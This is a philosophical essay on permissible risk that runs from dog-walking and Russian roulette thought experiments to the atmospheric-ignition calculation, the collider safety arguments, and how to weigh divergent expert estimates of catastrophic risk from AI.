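Burri thinks principles of permissible risk should leave out the size of each individual's risk. He shows how hard that size is to estimate with the example of an owner who is about to walk Faustus, his good-natured Pit Bull. From national figures, the owner works out that an hour's walk has a 0.00000137 probability of causing an accident, or about one in 730,000. He multiplies this by ten for the breed and by two for the crowded neighbourhood, then divides by five for his own experience, by two for Faustus's gentleness and by two again for the leash. The adjustments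 cancel out, so his estimate doesn't change. But he invented all five of them. If the breed actually multiplied the probability by 1,000, the answer would be about one in 7,300.

Even an expert would usually lack the data to put a number on the risk. If permissibility depended on that number, it would often be indeterminate whether someone may walk a dog, which Burri finds implausible. But if every relevant feature of an owner's situation makes her walks safer than average, the national average is at least an upper limit on their risk.

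Instead of a number for each person, Burri proposes that people should generally follow their society's rules of due care, such as leash laws, if the rules are defensible. For the rules to be defensible, figures for the whole society must support the conclusions that the total risk is low enough if people generally obey them, and that no other workable set of rules would keep it similarly low while restricting people less. People may make exceptions that fit a rule's purpose. A retired police dog handler who adopts an elderly Labrador may skip compulsory training, because she already has the skills it teaches. A novice who adopts an aggressive dog that can overpower him may be acting wrongly even if he keeps it on a leash, because a leash is meant to let him hold the dog back.

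Determinism doesn't threaten this proposal, because accident figures for a population exist whether or not the laws of nature fixed each accident in advance. But Burri has to choose a reference class for the rules, and the figures alone don't show how much risk is "low enough". The proposal is also least helpful for a new activity, which has no accident figures or settled rules.

Burri's proposal covers socially accepted activities in which nobody intends harm, so it doesn't cover Russian roulette. We can still extend it to the revolver cases by using the safety rule that people should treat every gun as if it were loaded, which all four shooters break. The shooter in Thought Empty might claim an exception because she had checked the gun, but the rule exists partly because people make mistakes when they check.

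### A gun that somebody else spun

The table applies these accounts to the revolver cases and to the case of the gun on the table. In that case, someone else spun the cylinder an hour earlier, and in this version it stopped on an empty chamber.

| Account | Live Round and Predictor | Blank | Thought Empty | Gun on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stefánsson, if perfect prediction is possible | no risk | no risk | no risk | no risk |
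| Stefánsson, if nobody could predict a spin | 1/6 in Live Round; Predictor could not happen | no risk | 1/6 | no risk |
| Bowen | unsafe | unsafe if the cartridge could easily have been live | unsafe | unsafe if the earlier spin could easily have ended differently |
| Smith | high risk | depends on the description | depends on the description | depends on the description |
| Burri, extended to a rule about guns | breaks the rule | breaks the rule | breaks the rule | breaks the rule |
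| Maheshwari | wrong, because killing is wrong | wrong, for the same reason | depends on which probability counts | wrong, if the shooter's evidence counts |

The gun on the table is a problem for Stefánsson, as it was for Lewis, even if where the cylinder stops is a matter of chance. An ideally informed reasoner would know which chamber was under the hammer, so on his account the sleeper faces no objective risk.

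Bowen can say that the sleeper was unsafe only by counting changes to the earlier spin, because no small change in how the shooter picked up the gun and pulled the trigger would have led to a shot. If somebody had deliberately placed the empty chamber under the hammer instead of spinning the cylinder, it would be harder to say that the sleeper could easily have died, even though the shooter's evidence and behaviour could be the same.

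Under the rule about guns, none of this matters, because the shooter should have looked and should not have aimed at anyone. But she would also break the rule by firing at an empty bed, just as Prichard's driver breaches a duty on an empty road. The rule gives her a reason not to fire, but it doesn't explain what the sleeper in particular could complain about.

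## 1942 to 2026: which estimate counts when experts disagree about catastrophe

Burri's rules of due care depend on accident figures, which don't exist for a disaster that has never happened and could never be collected for one that would kill everyone. People who take or permit such a risk must still use some estimate of it, and informed people's estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

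### Setting fire to the air

In 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb wondered whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each reaction released enough energy to start others, the reaction might spread around the world. Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Their report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, compares how fast fusing nitrogen would produce energy with how fast the hot gas would lose it as X-rays. If the gas loses energy faster than it gains it at every temperature, it cools before the reaction can spread. According to Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the report plots the energy gain twice, once assuming that nitrogen nuclei react equally readily at all energies and once assuming that they react much less readily at low energies.

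The report's abstract, which *Forestalling atmospheric ignition* quotes, concludes that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". Physics Today dates the report to 1946, but *Forestalling atmospheric ignition* states that Teller and Konopinski announced their findings six months before Trinity, the first test explosion, which took place in July 1945.

The best-known probability comes from a 1959 magazine interview by the novelist Pearl Buck with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. In the passage reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Compton says he would have stopped work if the chance of vaporising the earth had proved to be more than about three in a million. Buck adds that the calculated figure was slightly less. Three in a million was therefore his limit, and Nautilus gives the same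 interpretation. But Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, and one in three million to fewer than 800.

In 1975 the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the figure as a calculated probability. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, denied that there had ever been one. In a letter quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

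Bethe was right if he meant objective chance. The laws of physics ruled out a spreading fire, so its chance was 0, or very nearly 0, whatever anyone knew. But then the physicists would have exposed nobody to this risk even if they had exploded the bomb without doing the calculation. The same conclusion follows from objective chance in Blank, and it is just as hard to accept. In 1942 the physicists didn't know that the fire was impossible. Even after the war, Bethe (1946) called the public's concern about chain reactions in air and water "very well taken" and thought it needed detailed examination. The calculation lowered the evidential probability of disaster, though the abstract's "likely" is weaker than Bethe's "impossible". Anyone who couldn't follow the physics also had to allow that the physicists might have made a mistake.

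### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that possibility. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a one-in-1,000 probability of being flawed. If it is flawed, we put the probability of catastrophe at one in 1,000. The total probability is then 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001, or just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

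The probability of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which estimates that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and some papers with serious mistakes are never retracted. Bomb designers at Los Alamos also made a serious mistake in 1954, when they left a reaction involving one form of lithium out of their model of a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. They expected it to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

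Particle colliders give a closer parallel to the atmospheric calculation. Critics feared that collisions at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. The main reply was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. From this, physicists calculated that the probability of disaster was below two in a billion per year of operation. If each of the roughly 30 steps in their argument had a one-in-10,000 probability of containing an error, the probability of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the calculated limit on the probability of disaster.

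The argument did contain an error. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only observe a universe in which their own planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. After correcting for this, they put the risk of catastrophe at less than one in a trillion a year. The collider turned out to be safer than the original report had claimed, but its operators had relied on a flawed argument for five years.

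The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was that it might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this, each intended to hold if the one before it failed. Such black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays, yet the Earth still exists. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently had a 1 per cent probability of failing, the probability that all three fail would be one in a million. But the arguments share some physics, so a single mistake could undermine more than one.

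Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The paper argues that such a low figure tells us little, because the chance that it is wrong is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰. If the whole case for safety had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the total probability could stay near 10⁻⁴⁰ only if the probability of disaster given a flaw were about 10⁻³⁶, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that number.

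If the probability of disaster given a flaw were one in a million instead, the total probability would be one in ten billion. With 6.5 billion people alive, that is less than one expected death. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that up to 1,000 expected deaths would be acceptable. The collider would meet that limit only if the probability of disaster given a flaw was below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

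A perfect reasoner would set P(not A) at 0 or 1, because whether a calculation contains a slip is a matter of logic. Littlejohn's doctor faced the same problem with the widgets. Her evidence settled the answer, but she was still entitled to doubt her own arithmetic. The formula therefore describes what is reasonable for people who make mistakes, and it gives different results for different people. Bethe could check the atmospheric calculation himself, while a farmer living near the test site could only decide how far to trust physicists. Hansson notes that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the dominant part of a risk. The farmer could reasonably have judged the test more dangerous than Bethe did.

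### What people have asked about AI

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) come from surveys and individuals, rather than from a 30-step calculation that can be checked. They concern different outcomes over different periods.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its two latest surveys asked how likely it is, with no time limit, that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.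 The median answer to the question about catastrophe was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the previous survey, from October 2023, in which the median was 5 per cent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90 per cent of that year's 1,321 answers to the same question ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Some respondents received a version of the question limited to the next 100 years, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that the risk over all time must be at least as high as the risk within a century.

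The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts alongside a group of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked both groups about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate results for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

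Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario fits best. It would be a mistake to treat that share as the probability of rapid progress when averaging the two results.

The Forecasting Research Institute had already studied the disagreement by bringing together 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, reports that the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the groups closer, but neither group moved far towards the other. On a less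 extreme outcome, the death of more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the medians were 32 and 1 per cent, so the ratio between them fell from about 170 to 32. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities, 40 and 30 per cent, to a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI might do such harm and how far humanity would recover.

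*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025, used a much lower threshold for catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a more than 10 per cent chance of reaching that threshold by 2030 if business continued as usual.

Some people who build AI have also given estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, which develops some of the most advanced systems, put the probability of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that he also said "the risk from present models is low". A developer can consistently judge its current system safe and think that later ones may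 kill everyone. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and, second-hand, from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' fourth survey | extinction or similar disempowerment | no limit | none | median 10% |
| Concerned group, Forecasting Research Institute | extinction or lasting collapse | by 2100 | none | 20% |
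| Sceptical group, same study | extinction or lasting collapse | by 2100 | none | 0.12% |
| Hubinger | extinction | ten years | none stated | above 10% |
| Irving | extinction | none stated | none stated | about 50% |
| Williams (reported) | extinction | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | by 2030 | slow progress; rapid progress | 0.08%; 1% |
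| Same panel | the same | by 2050 | slow; rapid | 1%; 5% |
| Same panel | the same | by 2100 | slow; rapid | 2%; 10% |
| Same panel | AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | by 2050 | none | 62% |

Three of the entries are 10 per cent or just above, but they are probabilities of different events. One includes a future where people survive but permanently lose control, another covers extinction within a decade, and the third, which assumes rapid progress, covers a disaster that most of humanity might survive.

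A survey that suggests a probability of extinction may also mislead readers about what worries people. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Portfolio reports that only 3 per cent named existential risk. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, since someone can think extinction 5 per cent likely and still worry more about fraud or unemployment. But it is a reason not to treat the AI Impacts median as a widely held conviction.

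### Two averages and a safety limit

Suppose three equally well-informed forecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.01, 1 and 20 per cent. An official who wants a single figure could take the arithmetic mean, (0.01 + 1 + 20)/3, which is about 7 per cent, or the geometric mean, the cube root of 0.01 × 1 × 20, which is about 0.6 per cent.

When forecasters roughly agree, the choice of mean hardly matters. Six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety gave probabilities between 10 and 30 per cent for a natural pandemic. Samotsvety (2024) combined them with a geometric mean and got 22 per cent, while the arithmetic mean would have been 23. When estimates are far apart, the highest one dominates the arithmetic mean and a very low one can sharply lower the geometric mean. If the most sceptical forecaster changed her 0.01 per cent to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would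 stay at 7 per cent but the geometric mean would fall to 0.13 per cent. If she said 0, the geometric mean would be 0 whatever the others said. Since at least one in 20 respondents to the 2023 survey answered 0, a simple geometric mean of their answers would be 0.

The arithmetic mean is right if the official thinks that exactly one of the forecasters has the correct figure and has no idea which. This is Lewis's rule for someone unsure of a chance. But when new evidence arrives, the answer depends on whether she averages before or after updating. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. If the official updates her 7 per cent, she gets 43 per cent. If the forecasters update first and she then averages their new figures, she gets 27 per cent. The two answers agree only if she also gives more weight to forecasters who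 expected such a result. Geometric averaging of the odds gives the same answer in either order, but it is hard to justify to someone who thinks that the forecaster at 20 per cent may have the correct figure.

Comparing each figure with a safety limit shows what depends on this choice. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested limiting the risk of death from industrial activities to one in 10,000 a year for any member of the public. Each estimate in the table covers either the 74 years to 2100 or ten years, and I assumed the risk is the same every year.

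| Estimate | Yearly risk, if it covers 74 years | Multiple of the limit | Yearly risk, if it covers ten years | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 740,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.6% (geometric mean) | 1 in 13,000 | 0.8 | 1 in 1,700 | 6 |
| 1% | 1 in 7,400 | 1.4 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 7% (arithmetic mean) | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 140 | 72 |
| 20% | 1 in 330 | 30 | 1 in 45 | 220 |

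Over 74 years, the geometric mean is below the limit and the arithmetic mean is ten times the limit. Over ten years, both exceed it. An official could therefore change the verdict by changing the averaging method or the period, without learning anything new about AI.

The limit suits factories better than extinction because, as Adler complained, individual risk doesn't reflect how many people are exposed. With about eight billion people alive, a limit of one in 10,000 a year would allow 800,000 expected deaths annually. Even the lowest estimate, 0.01 per cent, amounts to 800,000 expected deaths in total, 800 times the limit that Ord and colleagues used to illustrate their argument. Neither limit accounts for AI's possible benefits, including the lives it could save.

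### What the developer believes

Zimmerman, Lazar and Oberdiek developed their theories with doctors, demolition workers and drivers in mind, so applying them to AI developers means extending them.

Lazar measures the gravity of a killing by the agent's own sincere credence. On that view, a developer who thinks extinction 10 per cent likely and carries on shows far less respect for people's lives than one who honestly puts it at 0.01 per cent. Awkwardly, this treats careless optimists most leniently. It also treats a company as having a single credence, though Hubinger doesn't speak for all his colleagues. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that executives sound calm in the press but express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). If Coxon is right,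 outsiders can't tell which credence to use.

A developer's own credence matters. If she believes that her work has a 10 per cent probability of killing everyone, she can't defend herself by citing a survey whose median is 1 per cent, unless she has good reason to trust the survey more than her own judgement, in which case she should already have lowered her credence.

The credence also has to be about the risk the developer herself imposes, whereas respondents to extinction surveys estimate the total probability from everyone's work on AI. Suppose a company's staff think extinction is 10 per cent likely if the company continues and 9.8 per cent likely if it closes, because its rivals would carry on. The company then adds 0.2 percentage points, which is still 16 million expected deaths. If they instead think closing it would raise the figure to 10.3 per cent, because the rivals are less careful,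 then by their own estimates they are reducing everyone's risk.

Some researchers reason in this way. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the probability of extinction at 10 per cent or more. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Irving thinks companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could stop on their own. Their disagreement is about what would happen if one company stopped, so neither the 10 per cent nor the 50 per cent estimate settles who is right. Every company could also make the argument for staying, since each might truthfully say that it adds little to the risk, even though together they produce all of it.

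### What only the developer knows

One might instead judge developers by the probability that public evidence supports. Anyone can check it, and the people exposed to the risk could cite it in a complaint. Openness helped with the colliders, because the physicists published their reasoning and two outsiders found the gap in it. The Los Alamos report was secret at first, so the people who would have died if it was wrong could not check it for mistakes.

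But public evidence can't be the whole standard, because a developer that discovered alarming behaviour in a private test would then count as imposing less risk if it kept quiet. The developer should also have to count what it knows and what it could reasonably find out. Oberdiek's standard treated the manager's unopened report the same way.

Suppose the available evidence supports a 1 per cent probability that a new system will cause a catastrophe. A further test has a 10 per cent probability of a bad result, which would raise the figure to 9.1 per cent, and a 90 per cent probability of a good one, which would lower it to 0.1 per cent. Weighted by their probabilities, these figures average 1 per cent. A developer who would cancel the system after a bad result can reduce the probability of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.09 per cent by running the test. If she skips it, she exposes people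 to 0.91 percentage points of risk that she could have removed.

This also helps with the man digging a ditch around an empty patch of ground, because it measures his failure to investigate by how much danger an investigation could have been expected to prevent. That amount was above zero whatever he would have found. This doesn't settle how much a developer must spend on tests. But if the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, 0.91 percentage points is about 73 million expected deaths, which would justify a very long delay. The test protects nobody, however, if the developer would release the system even after a bad result.

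A developer may also be less worried than the public because she has private tests showing that a feared behaviour doesn't occur, but she profits from believing them. Ord and colleagues warn that people who build models with a desired answer in mind tend to reach it, whether they want to show that a technology is safe or dangerous. They suggest dividing an assessment between a "blue" team that tries to be objective and a "red" team that tries to demonstrate a risk, with each criticising the other in turn.

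A low estimate of risk protects a developer's business, but a high one can make its products sound powerful. Coxon felt the need to add that his warning was not a marketing stunt. In interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. Palisade's sample is also biased, since it found people through its own contacts and most of those who agreed had something to say. We can't simply discount estimates for self-interest when we don't know in which direction it biases them. It seems better to ask for the evidence itself and give little weight to a reassuring figure that nobody else can check.

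### When forecasters who seem equally good disagree

When two people have the same evidence and are equally good at reasoning but reach different answers, many philosophers think that each should move towards the other, because each has as much reason to suspect a mistake in her own thinking as in the other's. Others hold that whoever reasoned correctly may keep her answer. If the first group is right, the concerned and sceptical forecasters of the 2024 study should have moved towards each other, but the midpoint depends on which average they use. Between 20 and 0.12 per cent, the arithmetic mean is about 10 per cent and the geometric mean about 1.5 per cent.

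It is also hard to say whether the two groups were peers. The concerned participants were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Specialists know more about AI, but they may have chosen the field because AI worried them. Superforecasters have a proven record of forecasting ordinary events over a few years, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

Counting how many experts agree doesn't solve the problem either, because experts influence each other. Kauk put AI Impacts's question to 241 AI language models and found a median of 10 per cent, with nine in ten models between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' had in 2023, but they were not independent. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and the training data probably included published estimates, which human experts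 also read. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that made modern AI possible, said that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of extinction within a decade, but that 10 per cent seemed not unreasonable. If many experts choose 10 per cent because it is a round number that others have used, their agreement adds little to the evidence.

A pooled estimate therefore depends on whom we ask, much as a frequency depends on the reference class. The figure is high if we pool only specialists and low if we pool only superforecasters. But the disagreement is itself evidence, and a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01 per cent must consider that she may be wrong. If she thinks her argument is 5 per cent likely to be flawed, and catastrophe 10 per cent likely if it is, the formula from the collider debate gives 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.5 per cent. A worried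 expert who starts at 20 per cent, with the same 5 per cent chance of a flawed argument, and thinks catastrophe 1 per cent likely if it is flawed, moves only to 19 per cent. Allowing for error thus raises the low estimate about fiftyfold and hardly changes the high one. This doesn't show that the worried expert is right, because her original 20 per cent may be badly wrong, but it makes extreme confidence in safety hard to defend without an argument as strong as the physicists'.

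### The highest estimate, or a range

Oberdiek's requirement that people describe risks in the gravest way suggests using the highest estimate a reasonable person could hold. Hansson's contrast between science and policy gives this some support. In science, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that something exists. A policymaker who waited for that standard of proof would ignore early signs of danger that ought to change her decision.

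*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies a similar thought directly to AI, using the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA had dismissed engineers' warnings. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before we must take it seriously. One objection is that the engineers could cite objective, well-grounded probabilities and AI's critics can't. The paper replies that the difference is one of degree, since the engineers had no large trials to draw on either. It adds that people who manage risks must often use imprecise and contested judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. Another objection is that anyone could stop any project by inventing a terrible enough disaster. The paper replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, and that we can ask how credible the people making the claims are.

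That is a good argument for taking high estimates seriously, but not for acting on the highest. As we ask more people, the highest answer can rise but never fall. In the 2023 survey, one respondent in 20 answered 70 per cent or more, and any rule that lets one of them set the figure for everyone needs an independent test of who is reasonable. Caution can also be a reason to continue AI research. If someone reasonably believes that stopping it would prevent a cure for a future pandemic, the highest estimate of that loss has to count as well. Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to answer the worry that their argument would forbid dropping a pencil. They reply that not dropping it is just as likely to end the world. AI differs from the pencil because people have described ways it could cause a catastrophe, but its effects on other dangers still belong in the comparison.

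The remaining option is to give up on a single number. Hansson thinks that almost all real decisions involve uncertainty that nobody can reduce to exact probabilities, and that we choose to simplify when we treat experts' figures as exact. A person could represent their evidence about AI by the whole range from 0.01 to 20 per cent, without claiming that any point in it is best.

Some decisions are the same across the whole range of estimates. Suppose a safety measure would halve the probability of extinction. It would prevent 400,000 expected deaths if that probability is 0.01 per cent, and 800 million if it is 20 per cent. If the measure costs less than it would be worth spending to save 400,000 people, people whose estimates differ by a factor of 2,000 can all support it, provided they agree that it would halve the risk.

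The range doesn't settle whether the risk is tolerable, because it includes figures well below the British limit and figures far above it. An official needs a further rule, such as permitting an activity only if every estimate falls below the limit, or forbidding it only if every estimate exceeds the limit. With estimates from 0.01 to 20 per cent, the first rule forbids the activity and the second permits it. Someone also has to decide where the range ends. Leaving out Irving's 50 per cent or the respondents who answered 0 requires judging who is reasonable, just as choosing a single number would.

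Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, has accused developers of "playing Russian roulette with humanity". Anyone who knows how a real revolver was loaded and spun will put the probability of a shot at about one in six, so the shooter can't plead that reasonable people disagree about the risk. An AI developer can make that plea, but she knows about the disagreement too, and the people she exposes could fairly ask why she acted on her own estimate when others who had considered the matter as carefully thought it was a hundred times too low.
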